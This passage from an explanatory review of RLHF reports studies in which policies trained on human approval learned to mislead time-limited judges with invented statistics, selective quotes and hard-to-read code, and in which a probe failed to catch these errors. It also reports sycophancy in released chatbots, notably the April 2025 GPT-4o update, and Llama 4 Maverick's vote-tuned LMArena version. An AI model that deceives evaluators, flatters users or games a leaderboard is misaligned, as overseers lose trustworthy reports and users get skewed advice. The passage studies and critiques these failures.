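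Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs change real people's comparisons. One group of participants recruited online watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Each participant then compared 15 pairs of videos of the car, with each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

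People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clip more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one participant from each group, the one who saw the crash is more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The crash may have made people more cautious in general, as well as changing what they thought of this car.

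These experiments did not use language models. The mechanism operates only if something happens after the part labelers see, so it should matter less for a finished answer to a question than for an agent partway through a long task.

### Judges with three or ten minutes

Wen and colleagues measured how far human approval can diverge from correctness during RLHF, using two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a policy based on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) read a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The correct answers came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. In the second, a policy based on DeepSeek-Coder (also 7 billion) wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, of which there were about 34 on average.

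Both policies first learned from demonstrations and then trained with PPO. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such stories, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. They used two tests because judges in a pilot study had written about 2.4 simple tests per program.

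The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question, with the story available, and the students had ten minutes per program, which they could run. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. They judged both policies on 250 questions in each task.

| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
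|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. After the model was trained against the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, since they used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before it.

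The judges' written explanations show how RLHF changed the policy's wrong answers. Before RLHF, its arguments for them were often irrelevant or self-contradictory. Afterwards, they were consistent and cited invented statistics or selected quotations. Wrong programs became harder to read and passed the judges' own tests, which the policy had never seen. One program passed all four of a judge's tests, and the judge was certain it was correct, but it passed only 27% of the full test set.

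In a control run, the researchers trained the policies on the true reward, and judges evaluated the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, this reward did not encourage good arguments, so judges often said they were unsure, which counted as not approving. A developer who relied on approval would have preferred the policies trained on the flawed rewards to the more accurate ones trained on the true reward.

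Adding more judges would not have solved the problem in the programming data. Individual verdicts correlated at 0.49 with correctness and at 0.59 with passing the two easiest tests, while two judges' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other. If the judges' individual errors were independent, the average verdict of a very large panel would correlate with correctness at 0.49/√0.63, or about 0.62, and the remaining gap from a perfect correlation would be error that the judges share.

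### The dispute over the training setup

Wen and colleagues present these results as the unintended product of a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique that appeared on the forum LessWrong and at the 2026 ICLR conference, dispute this. They had meant to build on the experiment, but found several faults in its code:

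- The reward models never saw the story. They scored an argument from the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could reward only what sounded right.
- The policy saw only about the first 480 tokens of the story during training. GPT-4o judged that this was too little to answer the question in 89% of training examples.
- The demonstration-trained policy already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, and in the critics' own runs of the original code, PPO produced policies that gave the same letter about 98% of the time.
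- In programming, roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs could be no longer than 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

They reproduced the rising reward and slightly falling accuracy with the original setup and the general reward model. They then gave the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They do not count this as reward hacking, since accuracy did not fall as the reward rose.

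In a reply printed with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they left out the story deliberately, because real judges can't check a long text in a few minutes. They describe the study as a model organism, an experiment that creates a failure in order to study it. They also say that truncation is common where developers lack computing power, and that the training never explicitly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither restriction. They add that in the earlier work Wen and colleagues cite as precedent, judges without the full story had debates between models or verified quotations to help them.

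On question answering, the critics have the stronger explanation of what caused the result. The original policy's accuracy was about 52% before RLHF and 50% after, on a task where guessing gives 50%. When a policy cannot find the answer and its reward model cannot check it, the policy can learn little from training except how to sound convincing. The claim that a standard pipeline produced this behaviour therefore doesn't hold for these runs, and the reported increases are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a well-built pipeline.

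The critique does not refute other parts of the study. It repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. In its run with shortened stories, reward still rose while accuracy stayed flat, as Wen and colleagues had predicted, and only human judges could determine whether the policy's arguments had become more misleading. If the control run on the true reward used the same shortened stories, its gain in correctness also means that the policy could learn something from them.

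The faults are milder in programming, and the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if those faults explained most of the effect there. But the reward there was a hand-written rule, so the result shows the effect of training a policy on the checks that judges usually make. It doesn't show what a reward model would learn from the judges' comparisons.

The measurements of the judges remain valid in all three setups because they don't depend on how the policies learned to write as they did. Experienced people with a few minutes per item approved between 48% and 70% of the wrong outputs they saw from the policies after RLHF. Comparisons collected under such conditions would partly measure persuasiveness. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strongly it affects ordinary training.

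### Remedies and their measured effects

Yeh and colleagues cleaned Anthropic's comparisons automatically, using a method designed around the sources of error they had identified. A Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters) trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of matchups against one trained on the original data. The win rate without ties is lower, and GPT-4, which judged the matchups, may score responses similarly to the reward models used in the audit.

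More time and more judges seem to help, though the evidence is indirect. Groups of people with no time limit wrote the reference answers for the story questions, and before RLHF, judges given three minutes contradicted those answers more than 40% of the time. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of time from that of pooling several people's answers, and the judges also had to read an argument that was often wrong.

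Access to the relevant material had a larger and better isolated effect, although on a reward model, not people. In the re-run by Chandna and colleagues, restoring the full story raised final accuracy from near chance to 72% with the model and prompts unchanged. Both the policy and the reward model gained access to the story, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better judging from that of better answering.

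Replacing people with language models can make labels slightly more uniform. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three human annotators with three leading models given the same detailed definitions of harm. On 392 conversations, the people disagreed about harassment in 43.4 cases per thousand and the models in 37.9, a difference of about two conversations. The paper finds that the people often reacted to harmful-sounding words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without applying the definitions, but agreement among the models isn't evidence that their labels were accurate.

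Language models can also help human judges by criticising answers, writing test cases, breaking a task into parts or debating each other. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that judges in their own study missed.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, could detect those errors without a human judge. Earlier researchers had used a probe to detect flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, with an area under the ROC curve of 99.3% (50% is chance). Wen and colleagues improved the probe and searched for its best settings, but it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs that RLHF had produced.

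## Observations of released systems

People use released chatbots for purposes that no benchmark covers, which can reveal flaws that smaller tests missed. Most of the published evidence of this kind concerns sycophancy, because users may reward a model for flattery and agreement that developers say they don't want. Companies rarely disclose how they trained a released model, so the cause of its behaviour is often uncertain.

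### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

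According to the longer account, OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

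A made-up example shows how a modest change in weighting could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a candid one, and the user-feedback signal scores it 0.5 above. The flattering answer's total is then 0.06 below the candid one's when user feedback has 30% of the weight, and 0.06 above it when user feedback has 45%. If the reference policy produces the two answers equally often and β is 0.05, the regularised optimum produces the flattering answer 23% of the time in the first case and 77% in the second.

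OpenAI's tests before the release did not reveal the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process included no evaluation for it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

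The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction when it used feedback. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some users try models before release and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

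Of the three conditions, elicitation is the most likely to have failed. In the A/B tests, real users saw the new policy's own answers and approved of them. The reward seems to have predicted immediate approval well enough, but immediate approval was not what OpenAI wanted. The developers' choices were partly responsible, since by their own account they already had a signal that discouraged sycophancy and let its influence shrink. Optimisation evidently worked well enough to change the model's behaviour noticeably, although nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close the policy came to the reward's optimum.

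Poor generalisation may have contributed. An A/B test measures averages, so users could have liked the model overall while the reward was wrong about a small number of emotional conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its posts don't include the weights of the signals or the result of training without the thumbs data. The case is unrepresentative, because companies have much less reason to publish a detailed account of an update that worked.

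### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Users of LMArena compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores on the Elo scale, which is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. Meta announced its Llama 4 models in *The Llama 4 herd* (April 5, 2025) and reported a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. This version ranked second on the site, but Meta released a different version for download.

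LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*. The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models had nearly equal scores. On the Elo scale, a model with a 20-point lead wins only 53% of votes.

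LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matchups. Its answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". After a statistical adjustment for style features such as length and formatting, the model dropped from second to fifth. Style therefore explains part of its success with voters, but the adjustment can't show how the model would have ranked if Meta had tuned it differently.

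Meta did not break the site's rules by entering a customised version, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and the version's name included the word "Experimental". LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site also let companies test several private versions at once without releasing them, and that Meta had done so shortly before the Llama 4 launch. Picking the highest-scoring version is best-of-N applied to whole models. If a company tests four equally good versions and reports the highest score, that score will be about one standard error too high on average.

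The two versions of Maverick show that a developer can tune a model to win many more votes. Whether this is a success depends on how well strangers' votes on a website reflect what people want from an assistant. The released version ranked higher on a broader index that combines many benchmarks than it did on LMArena. It was 15th of 101 models on that index at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The two rankings cover different models, so they are only roughly comparable.

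Meta's announcement describes its general tuning method but not how it tuned the chat version. The general method was light training on demonstrations, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta found that too much training on demonstrations or with DPO restricted exploration during reinforcement learning and worsened reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore removed more than half of Maverick's demonstration data, which other Llama models had labeled easy, and 95% of the data for its largest model, Behemoth. Meta gives no measurements of the effect, but its explanation is plausible, since reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers that the policy produces often enough to sample.

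### Do users prefer models that flatter them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 released models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They published an expanded version in *Science* under the same title (2026). On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. When members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a signature.

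The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, seems to mean percentage points, because it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero only because the researchers selected posts where the verdict went against the poster, and individual readers may well have disagreed with that verdict. The rates also leave out answers that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 general advice questions.

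The researchers then tested whether people like being affirmed. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66), trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Some of them may have been right, since nobody had established who was at fault. But the same changes appeared when people imagined themselves in disputes where the Reddit forum had judged them wrong.

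If the two groups were equal in size, the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A random rating of the sycophantic chatbot would then be higher than a random rating of the other about 59% of the time. If labelers also preferred flattering answers in 59% of comparisons, the regularised optimum at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a flattering answer by about 38. But each participant rated only one chatbot, and hired labelers reading about a stranger's conflict may care less about being told they are right. The estimate applies more directly to feedback from users, the kind OpenAI added in April 2025.

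Participants' willingness to return suggests a possible problem with OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If people keep going back to a chatbot because it agrees with them, long-term measures may also reward agreement. However, participants stated their intentions right after a single conversation, so the experiment doesn't show what they would want after months of use.

Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Hall and Hart with 438 people. Each participant discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or one with default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. The default chatbot's effects were close to the validating one's.

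Released models differ widely in how much they flatter. *SWAY* (2026) scores models' sycophancy for different ways a user might phrase a message. For plain statements of medium confidence about Reddit conflicts, three Claude models scored about 0.2, Gemma 0.42, Llama 0.64 and Mistral 0.68. Scores also varied with phrasing. Among high-confidence messages, Claude Opus scored close to zero on one type of question and 0.51 on a type of command. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave models the same prompts through their chat interfaces and their APIs, and found that the access mode also affected the result.

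These differences suggest that training a model for users does not always produce the same level of sycophancy. They don't show which training choices matter, because the companies' models differ in many other ways and there are no versions without preference training to compare them with.

### Sycophancy before and after preference training

A few developers publish the model from every stage of training, which allows a before-and-after comparison. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three such families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Preference training used DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and a related method called APO for SmolLM3. The researchers measured three things:

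- **Giving way:** how often the model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objects.
- **Shared opinions:** how often it sides with the user's stated opinion when offered two positions, where 50% is neutral.
- **Flattering advice:** how often it validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

| Measure | Model | Pretrained | After demonstrations | After preference training | Final |
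|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shared opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flattering advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
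| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score by an average of 4.2 percentage points in four of the nine cases but lowered it in four others, so the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. Most of the flattering advice was already present after training on demonstrations.

At the regularised optimum, equally rewarded answers keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, so a policy that learned flattery from its demonstrations will keep it unless the comparisons favour candour. These comparisons slightly favoured flattery. Yang and colleagues found a pattern in each model's activations that distinguishes agreement with the user from disagreement, and in all three model families the preferred answers showed it more strongly than the rejected ones.

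Preference training may still have contributed earlier, since many of the demonstrations came from language models that had themselves gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence. These results also cover small models and methods that fit fixed comparisons directly, so they don't contradict OpenAI's account, in which reinforcement learning used a reward based on users' reactions.

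### Verifiers and written standards

Rewards from a program that checks answers don't depend on anyone's approval. In Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, training with such rewards more than reversed the decline in strict instruction-following that RLHF had caused. This training may also have side effects. OLMo 3's largest increase in siding with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that Yang and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3's increase in the same kind of stage was only 1.5 points. If OLMo 3's rewards only checked whether answers were correct, they didn't directly favor agreement with users, and the increase was probably a side effect of changing parameters that all tasks share.

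Written standards let developers state what they want instead of inferring it from approval. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before the April update, but the updated model was still sycophantic because other signals outweighed the Spec and no pre-release test measured sycophancy.

Developers can also change a model's answers without retraining it by putting an instruction in the prompt. Lee reports that in a Georgia Tech simulation, an instruction not to simply agree reduced answers that went along with delusions by 73.8%.
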